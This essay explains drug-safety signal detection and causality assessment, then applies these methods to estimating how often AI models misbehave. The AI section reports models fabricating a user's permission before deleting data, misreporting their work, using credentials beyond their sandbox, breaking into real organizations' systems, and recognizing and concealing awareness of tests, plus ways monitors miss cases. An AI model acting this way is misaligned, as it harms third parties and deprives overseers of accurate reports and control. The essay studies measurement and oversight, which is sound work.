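With only one gamma distribution, the average of the updated distribution would be (*O* + α) / (*E* + β). Setting α and β to 0.5 gives the shrunken ratio inside the IC formula, so the two methods are closely related. DuMouchel's score, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), is exp(*M*), where *M* is the average of ln λ in the updated distribution. Analysts usually look at EB05, the value that λ exceeds with 95% probability.

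Studies use different thresholds for EB05. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, a study of heart and blood pressure drugs, required a value above 2. *Pharmacovigilance analysis of central nervous system adverse events associated with sevoflurane*, a study of an anesthetic, required a value above 1. A drug-event combination with an EB05 of 1.5 would meet only the sevoflurane study's threshold.

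Shrinkage makes a practical difference. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* applied four methods to online posts about methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders. The PRR and the ROR produced more signals than the IC and DuMouchel's score, but the study did not try to establish which method was more accurate. PROTECT, a large European research project, compared methods more systematically. According to the European Medicines Agency, such comparisons found that different statistics can perform about equally well once analysts set suitable cut-offs, and the choice of cut-off matters much more than the choice of statistic.

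### Testing repeatedly when the number exposed is known

Vaccine regulators can often avoid disproportionality analysis. Health systems record who received a vaccine and who later went to the hospital, so researchers can count both the people vaccinated and the cases of an illness among them. They can compare the number of cases with the number expected from the illness's usual rate. Since millions of people may get a new vaccine within weeks, regulators want to repeat this comparison every week or month.

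Testing repeatedly as data accumulate makes a false alarm more likely. If a vaccine is harmless, a single two-sided test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. If researchers run the test at ten equally spaced points during data collection, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. That chance keeps rising with further tests, because random variation can produce a significant result at each one.

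The statistician Abraham Wald developed a way to handle this in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes how to apply it to drugs. Researchers choose in advance a particular increase in risk to look for, such as a doubling, and repeatedly compare how well "no increase" and "a doubling" fit the data. If μ is the expected number of cases and *c* the observed number, the log likelihood ratio for an *r*-fold risk is

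LLR = *c* ln(*r*) − (*r* − 1)μ

The weakness is that researchers have to guess *r*. If they test for a doubling of risk and the vaccine raises it by 30%, the LLR will on average move toward "no increase", and they may wrongly conclude that the vaccine is safe.

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues addressed this with the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). At each look, it uses whichever increase in risk best fits the data so far. For simple counts, that is *c* / μ, and the formula becomes

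LLR = *c* ln(*c* / μ) − (*c* − μ)

when there are more cases than expected, and 0 otherwise. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains how researchers set the cut-off. Before surveillance begins, they decide how many looks they will take and how much data they expect at each. They then compute a single critical value that keeps the chance of any false alarm, over all the looks together, at the chosen level.

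Suppose that value is 3.5. By the third month, researchers have found 10 cases of a heart problem and expected 4. In a one-off test this would be strong evidence, since chance would produce 10 or more cases less than 1% of the time. But the LLR is only 3.2, so they continue monitoring. A month later they have 12 cases against an expected 4.5. The LLR is now 4.3, so they declare a signal.

*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used this test monthly to compare illness rates after vaccination with earlier background rates. When a result crossed the cut-off, the researchers ran further analyses to check the signal.

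Such checks matter because the correction deals only with chance. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American network that monitors vaccines through electronic health records, learned this when it tested its system on vaccines with known risks. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures in children than its newer replacement, the opposite of what the researchers expected from earlier studies. They found that recorded seizure rates had changed substantially over time, most likely because the clinics had become better at collecting data. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* adds that the usual methods assume old data stay the same. Health records often change between looks because clinics add late entries and correct mistakes.

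A developer that logs its model's conversations knows how many there were, so sequential tests suit a served model better than disproportionality analysis does. The developer would face the same problem as the vaccine researchers if it improved its monitoring halfway through and then found more misconduct.

### How well screening works

Analysts judge a screening method by its sensitivity (the share of real reactions it flags), its precision (the share of its flags that concern real reactions), and how much earlier it flags reactions than other methods do.

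The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) retrospectively tested a rule based on the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The rule flagged any combination of product and side effect with at least 3 reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1. The study covered 191 products and the side effects that regulators had added to the products' official descriptions between September 2003 and March 2007, of which 405 were medically important. It applied the rule to the reports that had been available at the time.

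| What the screening did | Side effects | Share of the 405 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged it earlier than regulators had noticed it | 217 | 53.6% |
| Flagged it later | 79 | 19.6% |
| Did not flag it during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

The sensitivity was therefore about 73% by the end of the study. The screening flagged 217 reactions first, by an average of 2.45 years. This lead probably overstates how much sooner patients would have been warned, because an assessor who saw the flag in real time might have judged the evidence too weak and waited for more.

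To get these earlier warnings, assessors would have had to investigate the 1,561 combinations that the rule flagged, about seven for each reaction it caught early. Whether that is acceptable depends on the same comparison of losses as a decision to withdraw a drug, but a false alarm at this stage wastes some of an assessor's time and does not deprive any patient of a medicine. On these figures, screening is worthwhile if catching one reaction early is worth more than about six wasted assessments. Withdrawing a drug therefore requires much stronger evidence than a flag that justifies an investigation.

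In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals from screening and other sources. It closed 894 of them for insufficient evidence, though some of those may yet turn out to be real.

Performance varies between databases and over a drug's life. Precision tends to fall the longer a drug has been on the market, so the European Medicines Agency suggests that regulators might use different cut-offs for old and new drugs. The agency found that analyzing groups of reports separately, for example by patients' age or by region, improved both sensitivity and precision in large international databases. In a small database, the groups may contain too few reports for this to help.

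Screening missed more than a quarter of the important reactions in the 2010 study, so regulators do not rely on it alone. The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of designated medical events, which it describes on its *Signal management* page as inherently serious and often caused by medicines. Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe blistering of the skin, is a typical example. Assessors give reports of these events special attention regardless of the statistics, because a medicine is fairly likely to be the cause even when there is only one report.

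### How the comparison can mislead

Disproportionality analysis compares a drug with the rest of the database, so reports about other drugs can hide a problem. Suppose 450 of the 600 liver failure reports in the example concern a single drug already known to damage the liver, and that this drug has 5,000 reports in total. A new antibiotic has 5 liver failure reports out of 500, or 1%. The proportion for other drugs is 0.6%, so the antibiotic's PRR is only 1.7, too low to meet the Evans criteria. If analysts leave out the known liver-damaging drug, the proportion for the others falls to 150 out of 95,000, or 0.16%. The antibiotic's PRR then rises to 6.3, and it meets the criteria.

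A product with a very large number of reports can hide signals for other products, which specialists call masking. Regulators worried that the many reports about COVID-19 vaccines might have this effect, and a joint group of European regulators has since assessed it. Analysts can remove a dominant product and rerun the calculation, but they first have to notice which product is causing the masking.

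The illness that a drug treats can also create a false signal. Suppose most people who take a medicine already have liver damage. Even if the medicine is harmless, liver failure may make up a larger share of its reports than of reports for all other drugs, whose users mostly have healthy livers. If 12 of the medicine's 500 reports are of liver failure, or 2.4%, its PRR against all other drugs is 4, as before. But if other drugs for the same illness have 220 such reports out of 10,000, or 2.2%, its PRR against those drugs is only 1.1.

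This is confounding by indication, and the usual remedy is a more similar comparison group. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tested this remedy on four drugs in EudraVigilance by calculating PRRs among drugs from the same therapeutic area. *Early postmarketing reporting patterns of resmetirom in FAERS* studied a new drug for fatty liver disease and similarly limited some comparisons to reports about people with that illness.

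However, the remedy can make masking worse. If every drug of a certain type damages the liver, comparing one of them with the others will make it look normal. The European Medicines Agency warns that this can happen when analysts look only at one group of patients, and suggests screening the whole database as well. When the two results disagree, analysts still have to work out why.

Publicity distorts the comparison in a different way, by prompting additional reports, which specialists call stimulated reporting. If news coverage of liver failure doubles only the painkiller's liver failure reports, there will be 24 out of 512, and the PRR will rise to 7.8 without any change in the drug. If the coverage doubles all reports about the painkiller, there will be 24 liver failure reports out of 1,000, and the PRR will still be 4.

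Publicity about something else can even make a real signal disappear. If the coverage leads 1,500 people to report headaches, the 12 liver failure reports will make up only 0.6% of the new total of 2,000, and the painkiller's PRR for liver failure will fall to 1.

Analysts can also track the total number of reports for each drug, which may reveal a problem that leads to many kinds of event at once, such as a bad batch or a new form of abuse. But the total also rises when more people start using the drug or when somebody submits the same cases twice. The European Medicines Agency notes that researchers have done little to test how well this monitoring works.

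### What a statistical signal proves

European regulators distinguish several stages in assessing a safety signal. A drug-event combination that passes the statistical test is a "signal of disproportionate reporting". According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), it becomes a validated signal only if assessors examine the evidence and find enough to justify further analysis. A member of the safety committee or a national regulator then decides whether to confirm it, which means that the full committee should look into it. Confirmation does not imply that the drug caused the harm. If the committee cannot establish a causal link, the signal counts as refuted "at that point in time", so new evidence could reopen the question.

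When the committee needs more data, it usually gives the company two months to supply them and then takes 60 days to assess them (European Medicines Agency, *Questions & answers on signal management*, 2026). It can set shorter deadlines for urgent cases.

Researchers outside the agencies are often less careful. Fusaroli and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 66% of published disproportionality studies over-interpreted their results. Some claimed that a drug caused a harm without addressing possible biases, some calculated risks from reports alone, and others gave doctors advice that the data could not support. More than 75% left out details that other researchers would need to repeat the analysis, such as the cut-off or the comparison group. Fusaroli and colleagues say such studies can cause unjustified alarm, for example about pancreatitis in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat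 diabetes and obesity.

Fusaroli and colleagues helped write READUS-PV, a guideline meant to improve these studies. A panel of 34 experts from universities, companies and regulators agreed on 14 items that a published analysis should cover. Authors should justify their choice of comparison group, for example, and report whether they read the individual cases. The guideline covers only reporting, so a badly designed study could follow it perfectly. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a commentary on the guideline, calls its practical value in reducing false positives "speculative" until someone tests it on real studies.

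The guideline and the European Medicines Agency describe the same main limits. A statistical signal does not prove that a drug caused a harm, and a drug without one may still be unsafe. Regulators also cannot use a ratio of reports to work out how many users a drug injures or which of two drugs is more dangerous. For that, researchers usually need a study that counts users, for example by following patients who take the painkiller and similar patients who take something else. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw the painkiller would want such a study, because a PRR of 4 could mean a handful of liver failures a year or thousands.

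## Measuring how often an AI model misbehaves

The developer of a served model can count its conversations, so it can estimate a rate of misbehavior, such as 3 deceptive answers per 100,000 conversations. Drug regulators cannot get such a rate from reports of side effects. The developer can multiply the rate by the model's use to estimate how many people the behavior affects. However, labeling errors or unrealistic tests can make the estimate wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

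### What to count

The numerator of the rate is the number of outputs that someone has labeled as misbehavior. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers leave most of the labeling to a monitor, which is often another AI model with written instructions. Those instructions strongly affect the count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), describes a monitor for lying that flags a task only if the model's final report clearly contradicts what it did. This monitor would probably catch the chatbot that claimed to have checked a timetable but miss a shopping assistant that left out the cheaper shops without telling an outright lie.

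The denominator of a misbehavior rate is the number of opportunities to misbehave, which developers can count in several ways. Anthropic often counts "completions", which are single responses from the model. An AI agent may produce 200 completions during one task. If 1 in 10,000 completions is deceptive, and each is independent of the others, a developer could report the same behavior as deception in 0.01% of completions or in about 2% of such tasks (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰).

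Tasks are also a poor unit when their length changes. Suppose an old model deceives someone in 1 of every 1,000 tasks that last an hour, and a new one does so in 2 of every 1,000 tasks that last four hours. The new model deceives twice as often per task but half as often per hour of work. The hourly rate compares the models more fairly, though a user who hands over whole projects probably cares more about the rate per task.

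### False alarms from monitors

Suppose a model deceives someone in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. A monitor catches 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of tasks that involve no deception. The table shows the expected results for a million tasks.

| | Deceptive tasks | Innocent tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

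Fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct. A developer that reported the share of flagged tasks as its misbehavior rate would report about 1%, 100 times the true rate.

In principle the developer can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, the formula gives back 1 in 10,000. But the developer has to know the false-positive rate very precisely. If the developer believes the rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the formula gives 12 in 10,000. If the developer believes it is 1.1%, the formula gives a negative rate.

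A better solution is to check the flagged tasks again with a second, independent monitor. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would leave 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms, few enough for people to read. But two monitors built on the same model may make the same mistakes, in which case the second check would remove far fewer false alarms.

Missed cases are harder to deal with. In the example, 10 deceptive tasks remain among the nearly 990,000 that the monitor did not flag, so a person checking those at random would have to read about 99,000 to find one. Developers instead test monitors on known examples. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this with a monitor for cheating. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cheating cases they had identified by hand. They still treat its counts as lower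 bounds because it may have missed other cases.

A monitor can also get worse as models improve. Many monitors read an agent's written reasoning about its next step, which works only if that reasoning reflects what the agent then does. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a monitor catches 90% of deceptions by one version of a model and 45% by the next, the number it catches will halve even if the model deceives as many times as before.

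### How many clean tasks are enough

If a developer tests a model on *n* independent tasks and finds no cases of a dangerous behavior, the 95% upper confidence bound on the behavior's rate is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which also applies to drug trials. To show that the behavior occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs about 300,000 tasks without a case.

When a review finds a few incidents, they give a range for the underlying rate. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organization's systems, or about 2.1 per 100,000 runs. The 95% interval is about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000, so the top of the range is about 14 times the bottom. These limits correspond to long-run averages of 0.62 and 8.77 incidents in 141,006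 runs. There would be a 2.5% chance of three or more incidents at the lower average, and a 2.5% chance of three or fewer at the higher one.

Even this wide interval assumes that the runs were independent. The three incidents involved six runs, and four of those affected the same organization because the made-up company in one test shared its name with a real website. Counting runs instead of incidents gives 4.3 per 100,000, with an interval of 1.6 to 9.3, but this calculation treats the four related runs as independent.

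Statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

effective *n* = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a scenario, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 scenarios 100 times each, and all 300,000 runs are clean. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 5,900 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000. More varied scenarios would help much more than additional runs of the same ones.

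The interval also holds only if the runs are representative of the use people care about. Anthropic's runs came from hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, on machines that staff wrongly believed were cut off from the internet, so the combined rate cannot predict what happens when an accountant uses a model to fill in a spreadsheet. The runs also involved several models, and the combined rate does not describe any one of them.

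Test design can affect the measured rate more than any statistical correction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports another hacking exercise, which AISI ran with internet access deliberately switched on. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with an interval of about 10% to 36%, and nearly 10,000 times the rate in the larger review, although the two counts cover slightly different behavior.

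### Published rates

Figures in Anthropic's own 2026 system cards show large drops in several kinds of misconduct between versions of its Claude models. Only some of this misconduct is deception in the strict sense.

| Behavior | Where Anthropic measured it | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report clearly contradicts what the model did | Training tasks that the models had in common | Opus 4.6: 0.59%; Sonnet 4.6: 0.46% | Mythos 5.1: 0.18% |
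| Obtains hidden answers and is rewarded for it | Coding tasks in training | Opus 4.6 through Fable 5: 0.12% to 0.44% | Mythos 5.1: about 0.06% |
| Gives a dishonest summary of its coding work | A test of honesty about code | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Fable 5: 4.6% |
| Uses credentials or files from outside its test environment | A deliberately weakened test environment | Mythos 5: 39% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
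| Gets around restrictions to finish a task | Monitored internal traffic | Opus 5: under 0.01% | Fable 5.1: under 0.01% |

The figures for code summaries come from the Fable 5 system card, as reported in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). The figures for the weakened test environment (sandbox) appear in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

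Sonnet 4.6 gave a false account of its work in 0.46% of training tasks and in 65.2% of the honesty tests. These figures could both be accurate, because the training monitor flagged only clear-cut lies across all sorts of tasks, while a dedicated test can focus on situations in which a model is more likely to lie. Quoting only one figure could make the model look either almost perfectly honest or very dishonest.

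The mix of tasks can have a similar effect on a single monitor's results. Anthropic also monitored whether models used or searched for passwords and other credentials they should not have had. In a fixed set of older training environments, the monitor never flagged Mythos 5.1. Across all of the model's training environments, including newer ones, the monitor flagged 0.43% of episodes. When testers gave the model a login screen but no password, it tried to guess the credentials every time.

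The login test suggests a way to combine rare situations with common behavior:

overall rate = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

If 1 in 5,000 office tasks involves an unexpected login screen and the model always guesses at the password, the overall rate of guessing is 1 in 5,000 tasks. A developer can use its logs to find how often the screen appears and a few hundred tests to find how often the model guesses when it does. This is much easier than waiting for enough cases to turn up in ordinary use, but it works only for situations that someone has thought of.

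Internal monitoring comes closest to measuring how often a model misbehaves in real use, though Anthropic's figure mixes its staff's ordinary work with test transcripts. The cases counted in that figure include clear examples of deception. In one, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it made up a quotation in which the user gave permission. Anthropic found no long-running strategic deception in this traffic and says the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own.

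Anthropic gave the same "fewer than 0.01%" for Opus 5 and described that rate as comparable to Mythos 5's. Rates of 1 in 11,000 and 1 in a million are both below 0.01%, so readers cannot tell from this figure whether later models improved. At 10 million completions a day, those rates would mean about 900 cases a day and 10 cases a day, respectively. A developer could easily publish the number of confirmed cases and the number of completions instead.

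The sandbox test shows a real difference between Mythos 5 and the later models, since a few dozen scenarios would be enough to distinguish 39% from 3%. But testers would need about 120,000 independent scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as the one between Opus 5.5 (3.3%) and Mythos 5.2 (3.1%).

New versions can be worse in some ways. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on Anthropic's overall audit of misaligned behavior, and it more often agreed to lie when the harm seemed low. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing a hidden side task undetected, so its low rates of flagged misconduct are slightly less reassuring than the same rates would be for an older model.

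### When a model recognizes the test

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage research and found no confirmed case. This result is reassuring if the models would behave the same way in real use, but they might behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

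AI models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, on the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. They also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model's internal activity already distinguished those tests as artificial. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

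AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects this. If 300,000 tests found no misconduct, only the 12,000 in which the model suspected nothing would then be evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its rate of misconduct would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

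The effect on a judgment about scheming can be even larger. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model schemes, and gives it one test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model fails unless it recognizes the test. If a scheming model recognizes the test 96% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of scheming only from 10% to 9.6%. Repeating the test would help if recognition varied randomly between runs, but the model may well recognize the same test every time.

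A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic has tried to measure whether the suspicion affects behavior by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that evaluation awareness appeared to shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the published misbehavior rates for this effect.

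A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it has recognized a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for the previous model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for scheming, expects more capable models to get better at concealing such awareness.

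This complicates comparisons between versions. After the exercise in which Mythos 5 acted against real people, Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

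Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's replications of that exercise, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) still recommends treating such attacks as important evidence, partly because the model often attacked even when, asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A failed test is therefore usually stronger evidence than a passed one.

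### Forecasting behavior too rare to observe

A developer may run 100,000 tests before release and then receive a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate from the tests what will happen at the larger scale. For each test prompt, the method estimates the probability *p* of the bad behavior, which can be tiny, rather than just recording whether the behavior occurred. For a specific harmful output, this probability can be calculated directly from the model, even if the model never produces that output in testing.

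They then convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They extend that line to estimate the highest score among many more prompts. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore shrinks −ln *p* for the worst prompt by about the same factor.

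Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100 million (10^8) chance of producing instructions for a weapon, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million (10^6) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 4.5 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, about 3.4 for 100,000 and about 2.5 for a million. The worst of a million prompts would then produce the instructions about once in every 340 attempts, although the developer would almost certainly have seen none in its first 1,000 tests.

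Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behavior across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecasts assume that real prompts resemble the test prompts. If an attacker invents a new technique, or a scheming model misbehaves only on a cue that appears in none of the tests, the forecast will be wrong.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied a related problem in small models. In one of its methods, importance sampling, testers deliberately choose inputs likely to cause the behavior and give each one less weight in the final estimate to compensate. If they make a risky input 1,000 times as common as in real use, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This worked better than plain random sampling, but it requires testers to know how common each input is in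 real use, which is difficult for conversations with the public.

Some behaviors may be impossible to measure well by any method. Anthropic says in its system card that some are so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioral tests.

### Monitoring after release

A measured rate of misbehavior may be wrong within months if the developer updates the model or people start using it differently. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for formal tests with known error rates. It cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. The proposal covers models that make medical predictions and excludes language models, but much of its reasoning applies to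 them too.

Dolin and colleagues would test separately for a change in the inputs and for a drop in performance. The second test raises an alarm when

performance before release − performance now > τ

where τ is the largest drop that the developer has decided in advance to accept. Keeping the tests separate helps to explain an alarm. If students return in September and ask a chatbot for more essays with references, it may invent more references without any change in the model. The developer can check by running the old and new versions on the same stored conversations.

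The sequential tests that vaccine regulators use generally require a plan for how long monitoring will last, but "anytime-valid" methods allow a developer to check after every task for as long as the model stays in use. Suppose a developer will tolerate a deception rate of 1 in 10,000 and wants to detect a rise to 3 in 10,000. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 3 after each deceptive task and by about 0.9998 after each other task, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. After 10,000 tasks, four deceptions would give a score of about 11, and five would give about 33, which is enough to raise the alarm.

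This guarantee depends on correct labels. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms in those 10,000 tasks and push the score past 20 almost immediately, so the developer should count only confirmed cases. Dolin and colleagues say the shortage of reliable labels is a main obstacle in medicine, where the correct diagnosis may arrive late or never. To confirm deception, someone has to establish what the model did and what it led the user to believe.

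### What outsiders can learn from public reports

Disproportionality is still useful to people outside the company because they usually have no denominator. Suppose a public database holds 200 reports about one model, 40 of them about deception, and 1,000 reports about all other models, 100 of them about deception. Deception makes up 20% of reports for the first model and 10% for the others, a ratio of 2. The number of users cancels out, as it does for drugs.

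Comparing reports about one AI model with reports about others provides weaker evidence than the same comparison does for drugs. A few models attract most of the public's attention, so reports about a single deceptive model can dominate the comparison group and hide problems in the rest. Reports also often leave out the model's version. A model that people mainly use as an agent will draw different complaints from one they mainly chat with, just as a drug for liver disease draws more reports of liver failure than other drugs do.

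A high ratio is therefore a reason to ask the developer for its logs, but it should not be the sole basis for withdrawing a model. A regulator that can obtain those logs would do better to count cases and tasks directly.

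## Deciding whether a drug caused the harm

When a signal looks serious enough to investigate, assessors ask whether the drug harmed this particular patient and whether people who take it suffer this harm more often than they otherwise would. Halsey (2014) draws the same distinction for vaccines. The two questions need different evidence, and assessors may be able to answer only one.

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 older people have a heart attack in a given year, and that 150 of every 10,000 do if they take a certain drug. The drug clearly causes heart attacks. But an assessor who examines one of the 150 patients may find nothing to show whether that heart attack was one of the extra 50. The best estimate is then a one in three chance that the drug was responsible. In general, if RR is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, the probability is

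(RR − 1) / RR

This assumes that the drug only adds cases. If it also brings forward some heart attacks that would have happened later in the year, it contributed to a larger share of the cases. A commentary in the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026) similarly argues that population studies estimate average effects, which do not establish how much the drug contributed to the harm in one patient.

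According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* page, the centre's staff sort single reports into standard categories but judge groups of similar reports by considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965.

### Stopping and restarting the drug

Much of the evidence in a single case comes from what happens when the patient stops taking the drug (dechallenge) and when the patient takes it again (rechallenge). If a rash fades after dechallenge and returns after rechallenge, coincidence is much less likely than if the rash had only followed the first dose.

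Both tests can mislead. Many illnesses get better by themselves, so a patient may recover after stopping a harmless drug. Rechallenge is more informative but can be dangerous. Doctors would not deliberately restart a drug that may have destroyed a patient's liver. For the worst harms, this evidence therefore comes mostly from accidents, such as a second doctor prescribing the drug without knowing the patient's history.

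Restarting a drug, known as rechallenge, gives weaker evidence that the drug caused the harm if it had not cleared the body first. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a case report, describes a patient whose depression improved after stopping the diabetes drug semaglutide and returned after restarting it. The drug takes about a week to fall to half its level in the body, and the patient had stopped for only two weeks, so about a quarter of it remained when they restarted. The case report therefore treats the rechallenge as supporting evidence rather than confirmation.

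The standard WHO-UMC categories combine this evidence with the timing of the event and other possible explanations. The table follows the definitions in a drug trial plan, *The West Africa Lassa fever Consortium pre-positioned protocol*, and a review, *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*.

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | Stopping and restarting |
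|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease or other drugs cannot explain the event | Plausible response to stopping; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs are unlikely to explain it | Reasonable response to stopping; no rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear |
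| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Disease or other drugs offer a plausible explanation | Not part of the definition |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data and are examining it | | |
| Unassessable | The information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | | |

A "certain" case must also involve a specific, objective medical disorder or a recognized effect of the drug. Assessors have to decide for themselves how soon after a dose is "reasonable" and how to weigh a good dechallenge against a history of heavy drinking, because the definitions don't specify either.

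### The Naranjo scale

Naranjo, Busto and colleagues tried to make these judgments more consistent by turning them into ten questions with fixed points (*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, 1981). An answer of "do not know" always scores 0. A total of 9 or more means the reaction is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

Suppose a woman takes the new painkiller from the earlier examples for a month and develops jaundice. Blood tests show severe liver damage. She drinks very little and takes no other medicines, and a full set of tests finds no sign of hepatitis or any other liver disease. She stops the painkiller and recovers. Six months later, another doctor who has not seen her records prescribes it again at the same dose, and within two weeks her liver tests are abnormal. The scoring follows the instructions on LiverTox,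 a US government website about drugs that injure the liver.

| Question | Yes | No | The patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | No, the drug is new | 0 |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug? | +1 | 0 | Yes | +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes | +2 |
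| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | No, after thorough tests | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Nobody tried | 0 |
| 7. Was there a toxic level of the drug in the blood? | +1 | 0 | Nobody measured it | 0 |
| 8. Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | The dose stayed the same | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No earlier exposure | 0 |
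| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes, blood tests | +1 |
| Total | | | | 8 |

A score of 8 makes the reaction "probable", though many doctors would feel sure after the second episode. If two other patients' cases were already in the medical literature, question 1 would add a point, and the woman's total would rise to 9, or "definite". If she had never restarted the drug, the total would be 6. If she had also been a heavy drinker, question 5 would subtract a point instead of adding two, and the total would fall to 3, or "possible".

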